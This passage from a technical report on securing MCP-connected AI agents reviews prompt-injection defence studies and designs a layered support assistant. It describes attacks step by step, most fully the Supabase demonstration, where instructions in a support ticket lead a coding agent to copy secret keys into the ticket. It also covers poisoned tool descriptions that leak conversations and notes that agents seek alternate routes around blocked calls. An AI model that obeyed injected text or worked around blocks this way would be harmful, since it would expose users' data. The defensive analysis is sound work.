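The numbers are too small to show that CaMeL is safer than the two filters, but the difference in completed tasks is large. An organisation might reasonably choose the language-model filter for routine work and accept a somewhat higher risk.

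That risk grows if the attacker can learn from failures. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, had a language model rewrite each attack up to six times, using only information about which attempts had succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the rewritten attacks got much further than the fixed ones:

| Filter | Fixed attack succeeded | Adapted attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0% | 28.0% |
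| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

The filters were weakest when the user let a document decide what the agent should do, for example by asking it to complete a to-do list. On such tasks, the adapted attacks succeeded about half the time against all three filters. CaMeL and ROPE track where values come from, so they do not depend on wording as the filters do. Some of the same researchers developed ROPE, so they had an interest in that result. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it reduced the number of completed tasks more than any other defence.

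*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to filters on outgoing text, finding fixed filters far more reliable than any model's own resistance. Rahman and Kim's results agree for secrets sent in plain text, but their encoding test shows how an attacker could get around such a filter.

The same study shows why short tests can mislead. A defence that repeats the original instructions around untrusted text leaked in 0.4% of attempts over 25 rounds, but in 3.8% over 277 rounds, as the attacker adapted. The study also gives some support to layering. On a scale where 1 is full disclosure, each defence that relied on the model eventually had a leak of at least 0.9. A combination of them still leaked, but its worst leak over 5,000 attacks was 0.10.

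The choice of model also still matters. In *INFUSE* (2026), published in October, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, but in 8.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.9% with a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 52.6% of the users' tasks under attack, compared with 75.0% normally.

### Tests on MCP servers

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences at Amazon with five models and simulated MCP servers. The attacks tampered with the task the user had requested. In one, a buyer's evidence in a dispute cited a false refund policy to make the agent pay too much.

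| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Delimiters | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| User's request repeated after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Removal of injected text | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Removal of injected text, plus a check against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| Policy on tool calls | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| Check that trustworthy evidence supports each change | 9.8% | 78.9% |
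| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

These results partly reverse the pattern in the two earlier studies. Removing injected text, which requires software to recognise it, worked best among the defences that left the agent useful. The policy on tool calls helped very little, because the agent was supposed to issue a refund and the attack changed only the amount. The pull request in the Pacman attack would also have passed a simple permission check.

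Adding a check against a plan as a second layer left the attack success rate almost unchanged and reduced task completion by about nine percentage points. Text removal lowered the success rate of attacks that gave the agent a new goal to 2.4%, but attacks that misstated a fact, such as the authorised refund, still succeeded 12.1% of the time. CaMeL's attack success rate may be low partly because its agent seldom finished a task and so had fewer chances to issue a false refund.

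It can also be hard to tell which layer is stopping attacks. Developers often switch off one layer and measure how many more attacks get through. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) found this method in 16 of 19 layered defences. It shows, using a gateway for MCP tool calls, that the method can mislead when a layer decides which later checks a request goes through, because switching that layer off also changes which later checks run. The researchers recommend a second test in which the layer stays in place but always gives the same answer. In their gateway, even replacing one layer's classifier with a much stronger one barely changed the results.

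The test closest to real MCP data theft is Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Log-To-Leak*, which used working servers for GitHub, PayPal and other services. The attacker ran another server that the user had connected, and poisoned one of its tool descriptions. The description led the model to finish the user's task and then pass details of the conversation to the attacker's server. With GPT-4o and the GitHub server, this worked 62.6% of the time without a defence. Three defences barely reduced it:

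| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| User's request repeated around untrusted text | 59.6% |
| Language model that audits tool descriptions | 55.4% |
| Check against a graph of expected tool calls | 60.5% |

One detector passed all 100 poisoned descriptions as safe. Another flagged 91 of them, but also flagged 136 of 159 harmless descriptions, because ordinary tool documentation tells a model when and how to use a tool. The researchers tested the defences only with GPT-4o, an old model, and one server, though they reproduced the attack itself in Cursor with GPT-5.1 and in Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

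An allow-list would not have stopped this theft if it included every server the user had connected, since the attacker's server was one of them. Hu and colleagues recommend that the host require separate authorisation before passing one server's data to another, but they did not test this.

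## Combining the controls in one deployment

An organisation that runs several controls needs to know how many attacks will get past all of them and how much legitimate work they will interrupt. Both depend on whether the controls make mistakes on the same cases.

### How miss rates combine

Suppose three controls miss 20%, 30% and 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

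0.20 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

If the controls tend to fail on the same attacks, up to 10% of attacks can get through, since the best control stops the other 90% by itself. In this worst case, the two weaker controls add no protection.

Suppose 5% of attacks look so much like ordinary requests that all three controls miss them, and the controls fail independently on the rest. If each control's overall miss rate stays the same, about 5.2% of attacks get through, almost nine times as many as if the controls failed independently on all attacks.

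An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 0.6% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. At 10% per attempt, the chance of at least one success passes 50% on the seventh attempt.

Combining controls also interrupts more legitimate work. Suppose each of the three controls wrongly stops 2% of harmless steps. A ten-step task has to pass 30 checks, so if the errors are independent, the controls interrupt 1 − 0.98³⁰ of such tasks, or about 45%. If all three controls always stop the same steps, the figure falls to 18%. Overlapping errors therefore reduce interruptions as well as protection against attacks.

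### A stack tested layer by layer

*Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2025) tested three layers of defence separately and together. The attacks were poisoned tool descriptions in a simulated office assistant, which ran on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 or LLaMA-3.5. One layer used a second language model to vet each description, another used cryptographic signatures to detect descriptions that had changed since approval, and the last applied fixed rules while the agent was running.

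| Configuration | Attacks blocked | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added layer | 41.2% | 93.5% | 4.83 s |
| Vetting by a second model | 63.6% | 81.2% | 5.87 s |
| Signed descriptions | 47.0% | 91.8% | 5.07 s |
| Fixed rules | 51.5% | 87.1% | 5.47 s |
| All three layers | 72.2% | 78.4% | 6.45 s |

The full stack blocked a share of attacks 31 percentage points higher than the unprotected assistant did, but the share of completed tasks fell from 93.5% to 78.4%. The vetting model alone provided 22 of those 31 points and caused most of the drop in completed tasks.

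These figures allow a rough check of the independence assumption. If the three layers missed attacks independently, the product of their miss rates (36.4%, 53.0% and 48.5%) would put 9.4% of attacks past the full stack, but 27.8% got through. The product is too low because the assistant blocked 41.2% of attacks with no added layer, and each layer's miss rate already reflects those blocked attacks, so multiplying the rates counts them three times.

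A fairer calculation starts with the 58.8% of attacks that succeed without added layers. Vetting lets through 61.9% of these, signatures 90.1% and rules 82.5%. If the layers fail independently, the full stack should miss

58.8% × 0.619 × 0.901 × 0.825 = 27.1%,

which is very close to the measured 27.8%. The same method predicts that the assistant will complete 74.3% of tasks. It completed 78.4%, so the layers' false alarms probably overlapped a little.

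The close match may partly be luck. Signing raised the block rate by 5.8 points even though, like pinning, it cannot catch a description that was malicious from the start, so differences of a few points may be noise. Optimised prompts lowered GPT-5.3's block rate on poisoned descriptions from 60% to 45%. The researchers don't report the same test for the full stack, so its resistance to an adaptive attacker is unknown.

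The paper's 21.6% false-positive rate for the full stack is the share of tasks the assistant did not complete, so it should not be counted in addition to those failures. A separate comparison in the paper lists false-positive rates of 28.2% for vetting alone and 21.8% for the full stack, which includes vetting. At least one of those figures is probably wrong, because adding layers that can only block should not reduce false alarms.

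Jamshidi and colleagues did not measure data theft directly. In a further test, the full stack of defences reduced the share of runs with unsafe tool calls from 36% to 15%, which is still too high for an assistant with access to customer records.

### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase provides databases for people who build applications, and its MCP server lets a model query and change them. In mid-2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated how an attacker could use that server to steal secrets through a customer support system. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes the attack:

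1. The attacker files a support ticket containing instructions for the developer's coding agent.
2. A developer asks Cursor, the code editor, to list the latest tickets. Its agent reads the attacker's text through the MCP server.
3. The agent follows the instructions and reads `integration_tokens`, a private table of secret keys.
4. The agent adds the keys to the ticket as a new message, where the attacker can read them.

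The database had row-level security, which limits the rows each account may read, but the agent connected as `service_role`, an account that bypasses those limits. Pomerium, a company that sells access controls, explains that the database therefore allowed both the read and the write.

The instructions arrived and the keys left through the same ticket, so a network filter would have detected nothing unusual, as in the Pacman case.

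Willison points out that a read-only connection would have closed this route for stealing data, because the agent could not have written to the ticket. The developer could still have listed tickets, since that requires no changes to the database. However, data could still have leaked if the same Cursor session had another way to send it out, such as a web-fetch tool.

### What Supabase changed and what it disputed

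In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025), Supabase accepted that anyone who connects an agent to a live database without further safeguards risks a leak. It disputed two other points, saying that no customer had reported a leak through MCP and that MCP does not bypass row-level security.

The first statement offers little reassurance, because the attack uses permitted queries and a customer who keeps no query logs might never notice it. The second is technically correct, since the rules still apply to ordinary accounts. But the agent in the demonstration used an exempt account, and Supabase acknowledges that the server had higher privileges in this case.

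Supabase had already tried to make the model more resistant to prompt injection. It wrapped query results in warnings not to follow any commands in the results, checked that weaker models did not fall for the attack, and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous text. These measures lowered the risk but did not remove it, and the company concluded that "guardrails alone aren't enough".

The post's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, the live data of a running service. Developers should use a test database or anonymised records instead. This removes private data from the lethal trifecta, so the defence works even if the model follows every malicious instruction. But the post says that many people who build applications with AI have no separate test database and work directly on the live one.

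For people who must use real data, Supabase's documentation recommends read-only mode and limiting the server to one project. Users can also switch off groups of tools, but this cannot block writes while allowing reads, because one tool, `execute_sql`, does both. Read-only mode runs queries through a database account that cannot write and, according to Supabase's notes for the server, disables other tools that make changes.

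Users turn on read-only mode by adding a parameter to the server's web address. Developers who register their own application for access must still grant it write permission on everything, because the server does not yet support narrower permissions. An agent that can edit its host's configuration, as Kiro's could, might therefore be able to remove the parameter and regain write access.

### A support assistant that has to reply

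A support assistant cannot use Supabase's simplest fixes, because it has to read whatever customers send, use real customer data to answer questions, and write replies. The job therefore requires all three parts of the lethal trifecta, so the company has to limit each part without removing it.

Suppose a software company runs such an assistant. Customers log in to a website to write tickets, and the host starts a new session for each one. The company builds its own small MCP server with three tools:

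- `read_ticket` returns the messages in the current ticket.
- `get_account` returns the customer's plan, invoices and service status.
- `post_reply` adds a plain-text reply to the current ticket.

None of these tools accepts a customer's name, a table name or a database query. The host gives the server a signed token that identifies the ticket, and the server looks up the customer from that. Injected text cannot change whose account the server opens, because the model never supplies that information.

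The company then chooses controls for each stage:

| Stage | Controls | How they could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Pinned tool descriptions; a filter that sends suspicious tickets to staff | An attacker finds wording that the filter misses |
| Invocation | The three narrow tools; a database account that can read only the current customer's rows and cannot read the table of keys | Somebody gives the account wider access |
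| Egress | Replies only to the current ticket, without images or outside links; a scan for credentials; no internet access for the server | The reply contains private data that the scan does not recognise |

The general session rule, which blocks all outside communication after a private read, would stop every useful reply. The company can instead restrict who receives the data. The customer is allowed to read their own invoices, so the assistant may include them in a reply to that customer.

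Suppose two tickets arrive. In one, an attacker with a trial account politely asks the assistant to copy the secret keys into the conversation. In the other, a customer asks why the company charged them twice in March.

| Control | Attacker's ticket | Billing question |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket filter | Misses the attack | Finds nothing suspicious |
| Narrow tools | Can fetch only the attacker's own account | Fetch the customer's two March invoices |
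| Database account | Would refuse access to the keys even if a bug let the model write its own query | Returns the invoices |
| Reply check | Finds no credentials, so the attacker gets a harmless reply | Finds no credentials, so the customer gets an explanation |

The attack fails even though the filter missed it and the model may have attempted to follow the injected instructions. The billing question goes through without an approval prompt.

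The filter will wrongly flag other genuine tickets, possibly including one that says "please ignore my last message". With the CASCADE pipeline's false-positive rate of 11.70%, staff would have to answer about 12 in every 100 genuine tickets themselves. This is a modest amount of extra work for a company that already has support staff, and much easier to accept than an interruption in the middle of a long automated task.

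The narrow tools also prevent some useful work. If a reseller asks about a client's account, or a customer reports a fault that affects many accounts, the assistant cannot look up the other records. Giving the assistant wider access for these tickets would remove the company's main protection, so it is safer to pass them to staff.

### What can still leak from the assistant

These controls would prevent the theft in the demonstration, but they leave several other routes open:

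- The account record might include notes meant only for staff, such as a suspicion of fraud. Row-level security selects rows, not columns, so the company has to exclude those notes separately.
- A customer might copy an outside contractor into a ticket. The assistant could then reveal the customer's invoices to the contractor, because its reply goes to everyone on the ticket.
- An attacker who takes over a customer's login can ask for anything the customer may see. The assistant has no way to detect this from the ticket alone.
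- A developer might later read the attacker's ticket through Cursor and a more powerful database connection. The ticket is still in the database, so the original attack could then work.

The last route is the most serious because it bypasses every control in the support assistant. The company also has to apply Supabase's advice to its developers' tools, by connecting them to test data or at least giving the tools read-only access. A test copy of the database that includes the real keys would not help.

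The assistant can also give false answers. For example, an attacker's text might cause it to promise a refund without revealing any secret. The company could require staff to approve replies that promise money, which would leave them far fewer to check than if they had to approve every reply.

The calculation with three miss rates does not describe this deployment well. An attacker can get a ticket past the filter by rewording it, but this does not change what the database account may read. The narrow tools and the account's read limits provide almost all the protection for the secret keys. The filter mainly helps with attacks that those controls allow, such as false promises and leaks to other people on the ticket.

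### How official advice applies to this case

Three organisations have published broad security advice for MCP. The NSA issued its guidance in May 2026. The Coalition for Secure AI is an industry group whose contributors include staff at Anthropic, Google and IBM. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) sorts nearly forty threats into twelve categories and links each category to controls. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, has written separate guides for users and builders of MCP servers.

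All three recommend least privilege, meaning no more access than a task needs. The Coalition for Secure AI applies this most directly to the Supabase attack, which it attributes to excessive tools and privileges. It advises giving each tool one clear purpose, such as running a prepared database query instead of any query the model writes. Following that advice would have prevented the theft, because the agent could not have requested the table of keys.

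The NSA gives more attention to the network. It recommends a filtering proxy or data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive information in outgoing traffic. Checking where traffic is sent would not have stopped the Supabase attack. The agency's advice to separate tools by the sensitivity of their data is more relevant to that attack, because a tool that reads public tickets would then have no access to secret keys.

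The advice on human approval varies more. OWASP's *CheatSheet* (2025), its guide for users of third-party servers, emphasises human oversight. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that people tire of frequent approval prompts and says safety should not rely on prompts alone, but it also suggests preventing users from turning them off where an organisation cannot accept the risk. The NSA criticises poor approval processes, but none of its nine groups of recommendations is about approval prompts. Because Anthropic's testers refused so few dangerous commands, the support company has good reason to require approval for only a small number of replies.

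OWASP's guide for developers, published in February 2026, treats MCP servers as high-risk programs. According to Cyber Compliance Watch, it calls for isolating each session in a container and forbids a server from passing a user's access token to other services. The Coalition for Secure AI adds that containers are not a strong security boundary on their own and suggests additional sandboxing. Isolation limits what a compromised server can do, but it would have done little in the Supabase case, where the server worked as intended.

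The sources also differ on gateways. Errico and colleagues propose running all their categories of controls through one gateway. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends gateways for centralised logging. The NSA warns that security proxies designed for MCP are still immature and advises caution about using them with sensitive data. A bug in the gateway or a stolen administrator password could also disable every check inside it. The support company should therefore keep its database restrictions in the database, where they still apply if the gateway fails.

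### Logging attempts, including failed ones

Logging can limit how many attempts an attacker gets, although it cannot undo a theft. If an attacker has a 0.6% chance of success per attempt and the support company detects and blocks them after 10 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 6%, compared with 45% after 100 attempts. The benefit is smaller if the attacker can easily open new accounts.

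The NSA recommends recording every tool call, its exact parameters and the identities involved, with cryptographic hashes of the results where possible. The Coalition for Secure AI also wants a record of the prompt that led to each call, and advises logging at the host, client and server. For the support assistant, the most useful records come from three places:

| Log | What it records | Question it helps answer |
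|---|---|---|
| Host | The ticket, the model's replies and the calls it proposed | What led the model to make this call? |
| MCP server | The customer, the arguments and any refusal | Did the model try to go beyond the current ticket? |
| Database | The query and the account that ran it | Did anybody read the secret keys, through any tool? |

The company needs to put the same ticket or conversation identifier in all three logs. MCP no longer provides a session identifier, so without a shared identifier, investigators would have to match records by time and guess which call belonged to which ticket. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for linking such records.

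Any attempt to read the table of keys through the support assistant's account should trigger an immediate alert. The assistant never needs that table, so such an attempt is either an attack or a serious mistake. This alert will produce far fewer false alarms than a filter based on the wording of every ticket. The company could also put a fake key in the table and watch for anyone trying to use it. This would also reveal a theft carried out through a developer's tool, though only after the keys had leaked.

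An attack that stays within the rules is much harder to detect. If the assistant sends a customer's invoices to a contractor on the same ticket, the logs record a normal account lookup and a normal reply. Errico and colleagues propose tracking where data came from and looking for unusual behaviour. Both could help, but only if the company can define which recipients are unusual.

Logs can expose the private data that the company is trying to protect. Logging hashes instead of full results reduces this risk, because an investigator can check whether a result matches a known document without keeping another copy of it. But anyone who obtains the hash of a short value, such as a salary, may be able to work out the original by trying every likely amount.

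Logs may also contain injected instructions. Supabase's server enables a `get_logs` tool by default. If a developer asks an agent to investigate a suspicious ticket and the logs include the ticket's text, the agent may read the attack again. Investigators should use ordinary search tools, or an agent that has no access to secrets and no way to send data out.

### When a control stops working

Each control needs a safe response to failure. A filter that crashes, for example, could let every ticket through or send every ticket to staff. The support company can plan for the likeliest failures in advance:

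| Failure | Protection that remains | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket filter is unavailable | The narrow tools and database restrictions | Send new tickets to staff |
| An update gives the database account access to the keys | The tools still offer no way to request them | Stop the assistant and restore the restrictions |
| A bug lets the model choose the customer | The database account still returns only the current customer's rows | Stop the assistant and repair the server |
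| The reply scan is unavailable | The keys remain out of reach, but private notes could leak | Hold replies for staff |
| Logs stop arriving | All the preventive controls, but nobody will notice an attack | Pause the assistant |

The second failure could easily go unnoticed, because the assistant would keep working normally. The company can test for it by regularly using the assistant's database account to request the table of keys. If the database returns them, the test should stop the assistant automatically.

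Refusing one dangerous call may not end an attack. Errico and colleagues warn that an agent may look for another way to complete a blocked operation, even when it is not under attack. The host should therefore end the session and send the ticket to staff if the support assistant tries to read something it should never need. The host need not do this for an ordinary error, such as a missing invoice number.

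If keys have already leaked, the company has to replace them, because changing the model, improving the filter or deleting the ticket will not stop an attacker who has copied them. It should then search its logs for similar tickets and check which customers the stolen keys could affect. After repairing the fault, it can replay the attack to check that the repair works. The developer of Tansive, an open-source program for running agents and tools, replayed the Supabase attack and published the result with the audit trail. Passing this test confirms that the system stops that attack, but not necessarily a reworded one.

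### Do extra layers give false assurance?

Critics of layered defences argue that weak controls can look stronger in combination than they are. Managers may multiply miss rates without checking whether the failures are independent. Staff may approve a suspicious action because they assume another control has already checked it. Each new layer also adds software to configure and maintain.

The CASCADE audit supports this objection. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş disclose that their first public paper presented the results of one rule filter as those of the complete system. In the second version, they said that the output guard had flagged nothing, when it had caused all 23 denials of harmless texts. If CASCADE's developers could misidentify which layer was working, a customer with only a product description could easily make the same mistake.

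Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found a similar problem in another MCP paper, by Siameh and colleagues. In their abstract, Siameh and colleagues claim a reduction of up to 94% in successful attacks, but their results give average reductions of 37.2%, 47.5% and 51.3% for three separate controls. They tested the controls one at a time, so the results do not show how well the three work together.

Defenders of layering reply that the layers should fail for different reasons. Supabase's warnings and experimental classifiers did not meet this condition very well, because both depended on a language model responding correctly to malicious text. An attacker might find one wording that defeats both. A database restriction fails for other reasons, such as a careless update or a stolen administrator password, which the author of a support ticket normally can't control.

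Controls that use different technology can still fail together. In the support deployment, an administrator might respond to an urgent fault by switching the MCP server to `service_role` and temporarily adding a general query tool. That one decision would remove both the database restriction and the protection that narrow tools provide. The company can reduce this risk by requiring different people to approve changes to the server and the database.

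The objection is therefore strongest against a stack of filters that all check the same text. It is much weaker against the support deployment if the company tests each layer on its own. It can set the ticket filter to allow everything, add a faulty tool that accepts any query, and ask for a fake key in a test copy of the database. If the database still rejects the query, the company has a working second layer. If the fake key appears in the reply, the narrow tools were the only control protecting the real keys.
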